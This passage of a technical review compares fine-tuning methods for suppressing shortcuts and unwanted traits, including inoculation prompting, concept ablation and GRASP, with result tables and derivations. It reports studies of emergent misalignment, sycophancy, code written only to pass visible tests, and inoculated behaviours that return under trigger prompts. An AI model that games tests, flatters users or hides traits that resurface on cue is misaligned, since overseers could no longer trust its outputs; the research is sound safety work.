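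On AmbiMath, by contrast, changing "first" to "second" in the prior reversed the rule the model learned. A similar test on comments would swap the positive and negative priors and retrain the model. If it still scored well, it would be learning from something other than the priors' meaning. Gao and colleagues warn that the method can pass on mistakes in a prior, and advise reviewing the prior sentences before using a model for important decisions. The harm from a wrong sentence would depend on how strongly its meaning affects the model, which the swap would also help measure.

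### Turning the prior into explanations

A trainer could ask a strong language model to apply the prior to each comment and explain the answer, then fine-tune the smaller model on those explanations instead of using the prior in the loss. Gao and colleagues tested two versions of this on Llama. In the first, the strong model saw the prior and the comment but not the correct label, and had up to three attempts to give the right one. It succeeded for 79.9% of the training comments, and the researchers discarded the rest. In the second, the strong model saw the correct label before it wrote the explanation.

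| Training | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Toxic F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, label hidden from the writer | 82.3% | 0.700 | 0.508 |
| Explanations, label shown to the writer | 83.6% | 0.690 | 0.478 |
| CPS | 92.6% | 0.864 | 0.773 |

Both versions did worse than plain fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues suggest that wrong explanations are either filtered out, which shrinks the training set, or stay in it as noise. Another possible reason is that the loss covers every word the model has to produce. If an explanation has 50 words, the label is only about 2% of what the model learns to predict.

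If 15% of the comments are toxic, a classifier that never flags anything agrees with the human labels 85% of the time. A strong model that had read the prior reached only 79.9%, even with three attempts. The model evidently did not learn from the prior where human raters draw the line between harsh and toxic. The labels contain that information, which may be why CPS continued to improve with more of them.

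### A test for the gender shortcut

Testing whether CPS removes the shortcut would require training data in which the shortcut helps predict toxicity. The data should include comments that mention a gender and comments that don't, with toxicity more common among those that do. The test set should also include both kinds.

The main measurement would then compare the false positive rate on harmless comments that mention a gender with the rate on harmless comments that do not. Plain fine-tuning, the multi-view control and CPS would each need a threshold at which they catch the same share of toxic comments, because a model could otherwise lower its false positive rate by flagging fewer comments. BPSN AUC would avoid the need to choose a threshold.

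If CPS improved this measure much more than the control did, the subtraction would be reducing the shortcut. If both improved equally, training on more varied prompts would be enough. Short comments should have a separate score. Borkan and colleagues compared two versions of Perspective, one of which Jigsaw had trained with additional harmless comments, mostly short, about frequently attacked groups. In that version, bias was clearly lower on short comments but changed much less over comments of all lengths.

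## Naming the shortcut in the training prompt

In inoculation prompting, the trainer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to every training prompt, fine-tunes with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and leaves the request out at test time. This is the opposite of CPS, which makes the correct answer less likely after a sentence that recommends the shortcut. Two groups introduced inoculation prompting in October 2025, in papers that are both titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025).

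Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, with every answer in Spanish and in capital letters. Plain fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

### Why a request can prevent a habit

If the request already makes the unwanted answer likely, the gradient is small, so training should do little to change what the model does without the request. Wichers and colleagues describe this as removing the pressure to internalise the behaviour.

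They also sketch a formula for it. With simpler symbols, it is

$$t = t_0 + k\,(t^* - t_s).$$

Here $t$ is how far the trained model relies on the shortcut when nobody asks for it. Before training, the model's reliance is $t_0$ without the request and $t_s$ with it. The reliance that best fits the training data is $t^*$, and $k$ is the share of the change that carries over from the training prompts to ordinary ones. Suppose $t_0 = 0.1$ and $t^* = 0.9$, and that $k = 0.8$ whenever the training prompts contain an extra sentence.

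| Training prompt | Reliance before training, with this prompt | Reliance after training, with no extra sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Request for the shortcut | 0.7 | 0.26 |
| Unrelated instruction | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| No extra sentence ($k = 1$) | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The request helps mainly because it brings the model close to $t^*$ before training starts. The unrelated instruction also helps a little, because a fifth of what the model learns stays tied to that instruction. The same loss applies to anything useful the model learns from the data, so a low $k$ has a drawback as well as a benefit.

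In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, Wichers and colleagues found that $k$ was usually close to 1. The test also showed that a request can remove more than the trait it names. When they trained the model on replies that were both empathetic and playful, with a request for playfulness in the prompt, it learned neither trait, probably because playful replies tend to be empathetic as well.

Tan and colleagues provide evidence that the effect depends on what the model associates with the request. They first taught Qwen 2.5 7B to answer in Spanish whenever the prompt was "You are Bob." They then trained it on Spanish answers written in capitals. Using "You are Bob." as the training prompt in this second round suppressed Spanish about as well as directly requesting Spanish. The same method had a weaker effect when they associated "Alice" with capital letters, so the results are only partly consistent.

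### Restaurant reviews with a planted cue

Wichers and colleagues tested the method on a spurious correlation by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct to score the sentiment of restaurant reviews from CEBaB on a scale from 0 to 4. Each prompt contained a review and a list of the topics it mentions, such as food or service, which made the cue easy to find. In the training set, reviews that mention ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and all others scored 0, 1 or 2. The test set reversed this link. Wichers and colleagues calculated accuracy for each score separately, averaged the results, and repeated the training at least ten times for each version of the prompt.

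They compared six requests for the shortcut with several controls:

| Sentence in the training prompt | Sentence in the test prompt | Accuracy with the link reversed |
|---|---|---|
| "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." | None | Best of the six; recovers most of the accuracy lost to the cue |
| "Give reviews with the ambiance category a higher sentiment than other reviews." | None | Worst of the six; still well above the test-time instruction |
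| The first sentence, but about food or shoe size | None | Much lower than with the correct topic |
| None | An instruction that any score is possible, whatever the category | Little better than plain fine-tuning |

The shoe-size sentence is the most useful control because, like the ambiance sentence, it is present in training and absent at test time. The change of prompt alone therefore can't explain why the ambiance sentence works better. The weak result for the test-time instruction agrees with AmbiMath, where stating the rule only after plain fine-tuning did not help.

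Wichers and colleagues published these accuracies as charts without exact values. The chart comparing the nine training sentences, including the controls, has a scale from 0.50 to 0.70, so the best sentence beat the worst by roughly 20 percentage points.

The same chart shows a test of the proposed mechanism. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each sentence elicited the shortcut from the untrained model, using the difference in accuracy between reviews where the link holds and reviews where it is reversed. This difference had a correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of the model trained with that sentence. With only nine sentences, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.59 to 0.98, and much of the correlation may come from the gap between the six requests and the three controls. This measure is less helpful for choosing between two good requests. For instance, a sentence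 that stated the exact range of scores for each kind of review did slightly worse than one that said only that ambiance reviews score higher.

A reversed test set also can't distinguish a model that ignores ambiance from one that has learned to give lower scores for it, because the second model would do well when ambiance goes with low scores. The formula allows for this behavior, since $t$ falls below $t_0$ if the request elicits more of the shortcut than the data contain. A test set in which ambiance is unrelated to the score would reveal it.

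In a second version, the cue was any mention of food, and the prompts did not list the topics. Inoculation again did better than all the baselines, so it doesn't depend on the cue appearing as a separate tag. However, a prompt could still bring out the shortcut. When the test prompt said that ambiance reviews score higher, the inoculated model relied on the cue more than a normally fine-tuned model did.

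### Toxic replies and changes in wording

Wichers and colleagues also tested whether inoculation makes a model write less toxic text. They collected about 24,000 replies that were both persuasive and toxic from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. They fine-tuned Qwen 2 7B on these replies with requests such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post" in the prompt. An automatic moderation tool scored the model's own replies for harassment on a scale from 0 to 1.

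Four of the five requests gave lower harassment scores than a test-time instruction to be nice, and stronger wording worked better than milder, but the differences were small. In Wichers and colleagues' charts, the average scores for all the training prompts, including the neutral one, were between about 0.09 and 0.13, while the training replies averaged 0.362. The models also learned little persuasion, scoring below 2 out of 10, compared with 5.82 for the training replies. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that inoculation removes toxicity while preserving a useful skill. Because it tests what a model writes, it also can't show whether inoculation would reduce false alarms in a toxicity classifier.

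The fifth request, for a response that would "trigger a moderation API", did not work. Results were even more sensitive to wording in an experiment on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's wrong statements. Gemma 2B learned from maths problems in which the user's proposed answer was always right. The request "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the trained model less likely to accept wrong answers, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Requests for praise made the model praise users less often but did not make it disagree with them more. The method evidently acts on the behaviour the request elicits, which may differ from what the trainer intended.

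In a coding experiment, training prompts asking for solutions that pass only the visible test made Qwen 2 7B less likely to learn to write such solutions. The proposed mechanism does not predict this, because none of the prompts had elicited such solutions before training.

### Adding or subtracting the same loss

Let $\mathcal{L}_-$ again be the loss on the training answer after a sentence that recommends the shortcut. Inoculation minimises this loss alone, while CPS subtracts a small multiple of it from its other two losses. The multi-view control in the CPS experiments adds $\mathcal{L}_-$ instead of subtracting it, but the control is a poor substitute for inoculation. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, it puts only about 3% of its total weight on $\mathcal{L}_-$ and most of the rest on examples with no added sentence, which inoculation doesn't use. The control averages about 76%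 on AmbiMath, against 97.6% for CPS, which supports subtraction within CPS but is not evidence against inoculation.

Neither group has compared the two methods, so we can only infer from their designs why opposite instructions can both work. A likely explanation is that the training answers relate differently to the shortcut in each method.

Some answers, such as a toxic reply on Reddit, follow the shortcut and break the intended rule. The trainer doesn't want the model to write such a reply unless someone asks for it, and inoculation raises its probability only after a request. CPS would be a bad choice here because its ordinary loss would teach the model to write toxic replies without a request, and its positive term would teach it to write them when told to be respectful.

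In AmbiMath, every answer can be reached either by adding 2 to the first number or by subtracting 2 from the second. Suppose a trainer used inoculation with a sentence telling the model to use the second number. To lower the loss, the model would have to learn the shortcut of subtracting 2 from that number, and nothing would push it towards the first number. CPS penalizes this calculation after that sentence. Its other two terms still require the same answer, which the model can get from the first number.

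The restaurant reviews also have correct labels, yet inoculation worked. The difference may be that the ambiance cue gives only part of the answer. For a review with a score of 4, the loss splits into two parts:

$$-\log P(4) = -\log P(3\text{ or }4) - \log P(4 \mid 3\text{ or }4).$$

If the model starts at 50% for both, each part of the loss is 0.69. Suppose the request raises the probability of "3 or 4" to 90%. The first part falls to 0.11, so learning the cue would reduce the loss only a little. The second part is still 0.69, and the model can reduce it only by reading the review.

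*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) proposes a measure of how much a request explains in this way:

$$A = \log\frac{p_s}{p_0},$$

where $p_s$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities that the model gives the answer before training, with and without the request. In the example, $A$ is about 0.59. A good request should have a high $A$ on the examples where the shortcut explains the label.

If this explanation is right, the model should learn less from inoculated training as the cue determines more of the answer. In a toxicity dataset where every comment that names a group is toxic, a prompt asking the model to flag such comments would fully explain their labels. Training on those comments would then do little to teach the model either the shortcut or the intended rule, and its performance would depend on what it could do before fine-tuning. Training on AmbiMath with inoculation alone would test this directly.

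The effect of subtraction should also depend on whether the correct answer agrees with the negative prior. In the ten-word prior pair from Gao and colleagues' toxicity test, the negative prior says that insults and attacks are non-toxic. The correct label for a toxic comment contradicts that prior, so making the label less likely trains the model to follow the prior. In AmbiMath, the correct answer agrees with the negative prior, so the same loss trains the model to contradict it.

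### Forbidding the shortcut

A trainer could also name the shortcut in the prompt to forbid it. Gao and colleagues tested this with the ordinary loss and an instruction to follow one prior and avoid the other. In one test, Diagnostic Anchoring, the model chooses one of five diagnoses for an invented patient. Of the 200 training cases, 100 include an early suggestion from someone else, which is correct in 70 of them. In the test cases, the suggestion is always misleading.

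| Training, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, no suggestion | Accuracy, misleading suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 65.8% | 37.0% |
| Positive prior in the prompt | 64.0% | 43.7% |
| Both priors in the prompt | 58.7% | 20.7% |
| Multi-view control | 68.1% | 40.9% |
| CPS | 68.2% | 45.2% |

The instruction with both priors made the model much more vulnerable to misleading suggestions. The mechanism behind inoculation may explain why. If a prompt forbids the model from trusting suggestions, the model becomes less likely to give an answer that matches one, so training pushes it harder towards that answer. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the positive prior also discourages trust in suggestions, and it helped. The combined instruction also raised the average on AmbiMath from 50% to about 77%.

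This test gives another comparison of signs. CPS beat the multi-view control by 4.3 points, or about 22 of the 500 test cases, a gap that could be due to chance. It beat the simple positive prompt by only 1.5 points.

### When inoculation fails

Some of the apparent benefit of inoculation does not depend on what the request means. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that fixed, arbitrary training prompts can also keep a trait from appearing when the prompt is absent. Zhang, Li and Wu's random string had the same effect on medical text. This effect, which corresponds to a low $k$ in the formula above, can suppress the wanted behaviour along with the unwanted one. Rephrasing the request from example to example sometimes restored the wanted trait, but often restored the unwanted one too.

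The request's meaning still seems to matter. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* studies emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit leads to harmful answers on other subjects. Strong requests cut the rate of these answers from about 7% to 0.3% or less in three 6.9-billion-parameter models, and requests that elicited the trait did better than placebo prompts. These results and the shoe-size control suggest that both effects are real, so a fair test of inoculation needs an unrelated sentence of similar form as a baseline.

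The method can also fail because the request does not change the starting model's behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that requests for harmful behaviour often failed to elicit it, possibly because the model refused them. The answer then stays unlikely, so training still has to teach it. Wichers and colleagues also saw signs that longer training weakens the protection, perhaps because the model gradually loses its original understanding of the request.

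Real toxicity data always mix good and bad examples, which causes further problems. After a request for bad behaviour, a good answer is unlikely, so it produces a large gradient. According to a comment on the two papers' joint announcement, *Inoculation prompting*, this gradient may teach the model to behave well in general, but may also teach it to ignore the request. The evidence on mixed data conflicts. In Tan and colleagues' test with a hidden trigger, a request that fitted only half the examples protected much less than one that described when the bad behaviour occurs, but Wichers and colleagues' requests worked on an equal mix of good and bad code.

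*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compares ways to handle clean examples, which do not show the unwanted trait, in six setups where they made up 5% of the data. One way is to give the clean examples a neutral prompt and request the unwanted trait only in the rest. On average, this preserved more of the wanted trait and let through less of the unwanted one than making the request in every example. The results varied, and in one setup the neutral prompt made the unwanted trait more common. The method also requires the trainer to know which examples are clean, much as balancing requires group labels.

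Even successful inoculation may only hide a behaviour. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), fine-tuned models never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but did so 90% of the time when given the inoculation prompt. Close paraphrases also brought the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that a prompt is more likely to bring a behaviour back if it puts the model in an internal state similar to the one during training. This predicted the behaviour's return better than similar wording did, so a trainer can't find all the risky prompts by searching for related words. That paper's evidence is correlational and comes from two behaviours in Qwen 2.5 models.

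*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tries to prevent accidental triggers by replacing the request with a learned label that ordinary text can't easily resemble. This helped against hard-coded solutions in two of three models. It failed on Wichers and colleagues' Reddit and sycophancy tasks, and on the sycophancy task it led to more agreement with wrong answers than the standard method.

Besides suppressing the shortcut, a classifier has to apply the right rule in its place. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* makes this distinction on a rebuilt version of the maths task, where inoculated models rarely both rejected the user's wrong answer and gave the correct one. The restaurant reviews were easier in this respect, because a pretrained model can already recognise a favourable review.

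The method also depends on the trainer knowing the shortcut. Mallen notes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that the best results in Wichers and colleagues' supervised training came from quite specific requests. A trainer can write such a request for a planted ambiance cue, but not for a cue nobody has noticed.

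## Removing a direction from the gradient

A trainer can look for the shortcut inside the model, as a direction in the activations or weights, and block that direction during training instead of naming the shortcut in a prompt. Most methods of this kind still require a person to name the unwanted concept. GRASP (2026) takes the direction from the weights of an ordinary fine-tuned model, so it might also catch a cue that nobody has noticed.

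### Removing a named concept

A language model's activations are the vectors that represent each word at each layer. A concept often corresponds to a direction in them. In concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, the trainer removes that direction from the activations $h$ during fine-tuning:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d,$$

where $d$ is a vector of length 1 that points along the concept. If $h = (3, 4)$ and $d = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. The later layers do not receive the concept during training, so they cannot lower the loss by learning to react to it.

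Casademunt and colleagues found candidate directions using either principal component analysis (PCA) or a sparse autoencoder. PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands. Someone then has to decide which candidates are unwanted. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) cite the method as a way to suppress gender bias.

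Mu and Chen's own method, CAST, does something similar for hospital notes. A model that predicts deaths after discharge may rely on templates, separators and standard phrases that carry no information about the patient. Their autoencoder has 8,192 features, of which 64 are active for any one word. A language model labels each feature as clinically relevant or as an artefact, based on the passages where the feature is strongest. CAST then subtracts the artefact features from the activations of a middle or late layer and trains only the layers above it.

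Mu and Chen report better predictions than ordinary fine-tuning on 49,832 notes, about 1,830 of which were followed by a death within 30 days. But the training and test notes come from the same database and share its documentation habits, so this result does not show how well the model would predict at another hospital.

### Describing the cue in a prompt

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Using Latent Space Geometry*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026; not the group that developed CPS) find the direction from a short description. Their method, PRIFT, uses a pretrained encoder that turns a whole text into one vector. In one of their datasets, most positive restaurant reviews imitate Shakespeare and most negative ones imitate Hemingway. The trainer encodes a prompt such as "A text written in the style of Hemingway", and the resulting vector, $v_s$, is the direction for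 that style.

For each review vector $h$, the product $\alpha = h \cdot v_s$ measures how strongly the review shows the style. PRIFT assigns each review to the style with the highest $\alpha$, then moves it towards the average for that style, $\bar\alpha_s$:

$$\hat h = h - \lambda(\alpha - \bar\alpha_s)\,v_s.$$

If $\lambda = 1$ and the average is 0.20, a review at 0.30 moves to 0.20. An ordinary projection would move it to zero.

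This adjustment removes differences among the Hemingway reviews, but a classifier may still be able to tell them from the Shakespeare reviews, and the difference between the two styles is what predicts the label. PRIFT therefore also trains its classifier with group DRO, using the inferred styles to form the groups. The classifier is a single linear layer, and the encoder stays frozen.

| Worst-group accuracy | CivilComments | MNLI | Restaurant reviews | Beer reviews |
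|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 57.4% | 67.9% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| Projection only | 65.8% | 73.8% | 87.8% | 82.1% |
| Group DRO only | 63.4% | 71.4% | 85.6% | 70.0% |
| PRIFT | 74.1% | 79.6% | 91.2% | 93.0% |

The combination did best on every dataset, even though each part alone made the beer classifier worse. The two review sets have only 1,810 and 1,235 training examples, so PRIFT can work without much data. The CivilComments score is uncertain because the paper gives it as 74.1% in the main tables, 78.1% in the text and 88.1% in a later comparison. With the true identity tags instead of inferred ones, PRIFT scored 78.2%.

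Much of the performance seems to come from the encoder. PRIFT initialises its classifier with prompts that describe the labels and the cue. When Gao, Chen and colleagues swapped the "positive" and "negative" prompts, worst-group accuracy on the restaurant reviews fell from 91.2% to 13.3%. A linear classifier can normally recover from a bad initialisation, so training probably changed this one very little.

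### How GRASP finds and blocks a direction

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* introduces GRASP, which needs no description of the cue. It relies on singular value decomposition, which writes the change that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each component makes the layer add something along the output direction $u_i$ whenever its input contains the direction $v_i$. The strengths $\sigma_i$ run from largest to smallest. GRASP has three steps:

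1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the ordinary way.
2. For each weight matrix, save the directions $u$ and $v$ of the largest component of the LoRA update.
3. Discard the update, restart from the pretrained model and fine-tune again, each time subtracting from the gradient $G$ its component along $uv^\top$.

The number $u^\top W v$ measures how strongly the matrix $W$ connects $v$ to $u$. GRASP tries to hold this number at its pretrained value while otherwise following the gradient as closely as possible. The projected gradient $D$ is therefore the solution to

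$$\min_D \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|D - G\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad u^\top D v = 0.$$

To solve it, add the constraint to the objective with a multiplier $\mu$, giving $\tfrac{1}{2}\|D-G\|^2 + \mu\,u^\top D v$. Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives $D = G - \mu\,uv^\top$. Since $u$ and $v$ have length 1, putting this into the constraint gives $\mu = u^\top G v$, and so

$$D = G - (u^\top G v)\,uv^\top.$$

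For example, take $u = v = (1, 0)$ and

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $u^\top G v = 3$, and the projected gradient is

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} - 3\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

GRASP changes only one number in the gradient. Removing $u$ from the layer's output, as in CAFT, would set the gradient's whole top row to zero. It would also remove anything the pretrained matrix already contributes along $u$, which the task may need. GRASP keeps that contribution, so it does not remove any reliance on a shortcut that the pretrained model already has. Penalizing distance from the pretrained weights has the same limitation.

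The projection is not quite exact in practice. The GRASP researchers used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the gradient before each update, so a little of the blocked direction can return. Across 196 weight matrices in one model, the component along the blocked direction averaged 72% of the size of the whole update after plain fine-tuning and 1.5% with GRASP.

### The assumptions behind it

Nothing in the decomposition says that the largest component is the unwanted one. The paper proves that it will be close to the unwanted one under three assumptions:

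1. **Consistency:** the unwanted trait pushes the weights in the same direction in every training example, and only the strength of the push varies.
2. **Complexity:** the intended task has many parts, so its push is spread fairly evenly over many directions.
3. **Surprise:** the push from the unwanted trait is much stronger than the average push from the task and the random variation between examples. The reasoning is that the pretrained model can already do some of the task but does not expect the trait to accompany it.

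The first theorem shows that the saved directions then approximate those of the unwanted trait. The approximation improves as the task becomes more complex and the trait more surprising. If the trait's push is $R$ times as strong as the task's and the task is spread over $r$ directions, the match (where 1 is perfect) is at least $1 - 2/(R\sqrt{r})$, apart from sampling error. With $R = 4$, this bound is 0.9 for a task with 25 directions and 0.5 for a task with one. More data reduces only the sampling error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. The error would be almost eight times as large with 100 examples as with 6,000, so a small training set makes the direction harder to find.

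The second theorem shows that the projection removes nearly all of the unwanted part of later gradients but only a small fraction, on the order of $1/\sqrt{r}$, of the task-related part. Both proofs treat the final update as a sum of the gradients from all the examples, which is a simplification because in real training the gradients change as the model learns.

### Three tests on generated text

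The first test concerns emergent misalignment. The GRASP researchers fine-tuned a coding model with 32 billion parameters on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then asked it eight general questions 100 times each. The intended task was to write insecure code, and the unwanted result was harmful answers to the general questions. The table gives the share of misaligned answers, both excluding and including incoherent ones, and the share of insecure code on 1,000 new coding prompts. On those prompts, 39.9% of the original model's code was insecure.

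| Training | Misaligned, coherent only | Misaligned, all | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | not given | 84.8% |
| CAFT with sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | not given | 87.3% |
| Projection, labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

GRASP removed all the measured misalignment and, after three epochs, kept 98% of the plain model's task score. This comparison slightly favors GRASP, because the plain model trained for only about two epochs. After two epochs, GRASP's task score was close to those of both versions of CAFT. GRASP's advantage in misalignment over CAFT with PCA is also small, since its result of no misaligned answers out of 800 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%.

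The fourth row uses a direction that the researchers calculated from answers labelled as aligned or misaligned. After one epoch, only 0.6% of coherent answers were misaligned, but misalignment returned after a second epoch. The researchers conclude that the model had learned the same behaviour through other directions.

The other two tests used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. One training set had 7,049 conversations with subtly bad medical advice. The model was again meant to reproduce the bad advice, scored from 0 to 5, without giving harmful answers on other subjects. The other training set had 3,407 Reddit posts about money, 70% of them right-leaning. GPT-4o then scored the political lean of the trained model's texts on topics such as immigration, from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and the substance of its financial advice, from 0 to 5.

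| Training | Misaligned answers | Medical task | Political lean | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | not given | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| Direction removed from activations in training | 1.3% | 2.85 | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| Direction removed from activations in use | 0.3% | 1.18 | 0.416 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 | 0.397 | 0.99 |

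All three interventions use directions from the same unsupervised method, so the table mainly compares where to apply those directions. In the medical test, GRASP cut misalignment to about a fifth without lowering the task score. Removing the direction from activations during training gave a better task score than GRASP but left more misalignment.

In the political test, GRASP removed 55% of the drift to the right. The reported improvement in financial advice is only relative to plain fine-tuning. The model gave more substantial advice before any fine-tuning (1.69 against 0.99), so this test provides little evidence about whether GRASP preserves a useful new skill.

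### Judging what the direction means

None of the three tests involves a classifier, and toxicity classification may not meet the assumptions. An identity word appears in only some comments, so its effect on the gradient isn't present in every example. The task may also be too simple, because every example trains the model to raise the score of one of two labels and lower the other. The largest component could then be the intended distinction between toxic and harmless comments.

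GRASP blocks the largest component whether or not the training set contains a shortcut. It uses prior knowledge only when someone judges whether the direction it found is unwanted. In the three tests, the researchers already knew which trait to look for. A user who didn't know what the shortcut was would have to compare the two fine-tuned models and work out what had changed.

The paper suggests a check that needs no labels. If a single trait dominates the update, the first component should be much larger than the second across layers. In the medical and political models, the first component was on average 2.3 and 2.8 times as large as the second, respectively. This supports the idea of one dominant direction but doesn't show what that direction does.

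The researchers also argue that the direction cannot have encoded the coding task, because the model still learned that task without it. But they retrained the model after blocking the direction. If it could learn misalignment in another way in the labelled-direction test, it could also have learned to write insecure code in another way. The rise in GRASP's task score from 86.2% to 92.3% with an extra epoch would fit that explanation.

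### Removing the smallest components instead

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, a paper for an ICML workshop, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They fine-tune all the weights, decompose the update in the same way and keep only the $k$ largest components:

$$\widetilde W = W_{base} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top.$$

They do no further training. If the shortcut is in the small components, this should remove it and leave the task mostly intact.

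They tested three models on CivilComments, MNLI, question pairs and FEVER, where a model checks claims against evidence. None of these datasets had a planted cue. They measured the gap in accuracy between examples that fit the shortcut and examples that do not, with three training runs per model. The table shows the largest reduction in this gap with a loss of less than two points in overall accuracy. The share of components kept is in brackets.

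| Dataset | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 68% (20%) | 42% (20%) | 60% (5%) |
| MNLI | 41% (5%) | 23% (10%) | 45% (5%) |
| FEVER | 42% (20%) | 34% (15%) | 44% (10%) |
| Question pairs | 45% (5%) | 45% (5%) | 38% (5%) |

The gap shrank in all 12 cases. Sun and Troitskii claim in their abstract a reduction of up to fivefold on CivilComments, which would be 80%, but the best result in the table is 68%, or about threefold.

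Keeping the smallest components instead made accuracy collapse faster than the gap shrank, and keeping a random selection gave results in between, so it matters which components are kept. But the method may partly work by moving the model back towards its original weights, which had not learned the shortcut. The small components are a large part of the update, since it takes about three-quarters of all the components to account for 90% of its squared size. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that they cannot separate this effect from selective removal of the shortcut. Shrinking the whole update by a constant factor would be a useful control.

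They describe the method as label-free, but only the truncation itself works without labels. The best share to keep varied from 5% to 20%, and they identified it from the gap, which requires group labels on the evaluation data.

### Whether both can be right

GRASP places the shortcut in the largest component, while *Shortcuts in the Tail* places it among the smallest. They most likely disagree because the decomposition sorts components by size, not by meaning. Suppose an update has just two components, one for the task and one for a shortcut. If the shortcut is stronger, GRASP blocks it, but keeping only the largest component preserves it. If the task is stronger, GRASP blocks the task, and keeping only the largest component removes the shortcut.

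GRASP's assumption that the trait is surprising fits the insecure code dataset much better than CivilComments. Every insecure code example came from the same kind of prompt, which asked for hidden vulnerabilities, so the trait is strong and consistent. In CivilComments, mentioning an identity is only a weak cue for toxicity.

An experiment by Sun and Troitskii supports this explanation. They added a marker to every negative film review in a training set and to none of the positive ones. On test reviews where the marker was uninformative, the fine-tuned model was 51% accurate, compared with 88% for the original model. Keeping the top 20% of components reduced the gap by only about 24%, so most of this strong shortcut was in the larger components, as GRASP would predict. Accuracy recovered to 87% only when they kept the top 5%. They attribute this to the marker being the only thing the model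 could learn, but it could also have learned from the opinions in the reviews. A simpler explanation is that the marker was the easiest and most reliable cue.

The two methods also divide the update at different points. In a matrix with 1,000 components, keeping 5% to 20% means keeping the largest 50 to 200, including the one GRASP would block. A shortcut could be partly in the first component and partly in the small ones, and then both methods would help. The LoRA updates in the GRASP tests had at most 16 or 32 components, so they had no comparable tail of small components. When Sun and Troitskii trained with LoRA at several ranks, none of the models matched full fine-tuning in accuracy while also reducing the gap, so the pattern they found may be specific to full fine-tuning.

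Another difference is that a model trained with GRASP can relearn the task through other directions, while a truncated model isn't retrained. The collapse in accuracy after removing the largest components therefore doesn't show that GRASP would fail on a classifier.

The choice of measure explains less, but it affects how good the truncation results look. Sun and Troitskii weight the groups equally in their evaluation. Suppose truncation changes a model's accuracy from 96% to 86% on examples that fit the shortcut, and from 66% to 76% on those that don't. The gap between the groups falls by two-thirds while overall accuracy stays at 81%, but half of the reduction comes from lower accuracy on the first group. GRASP's tests count harmful or partisan answers, so they have no equivalent trade-off between groups.

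A trainer with a few dozen counterexamples could check where the shortcut lies in a particular model. They could remove different sets of components from a copy of the fine-tuned model, largest first and then smallest first, and see which removals improve accuracy on the counterexamples without lowering it elsewhere. A similar check with gradients would resemble the alignment margin from AmbiMath. Either check would reintroduce prior knowledge, because someone has to recognise the counterexamples.
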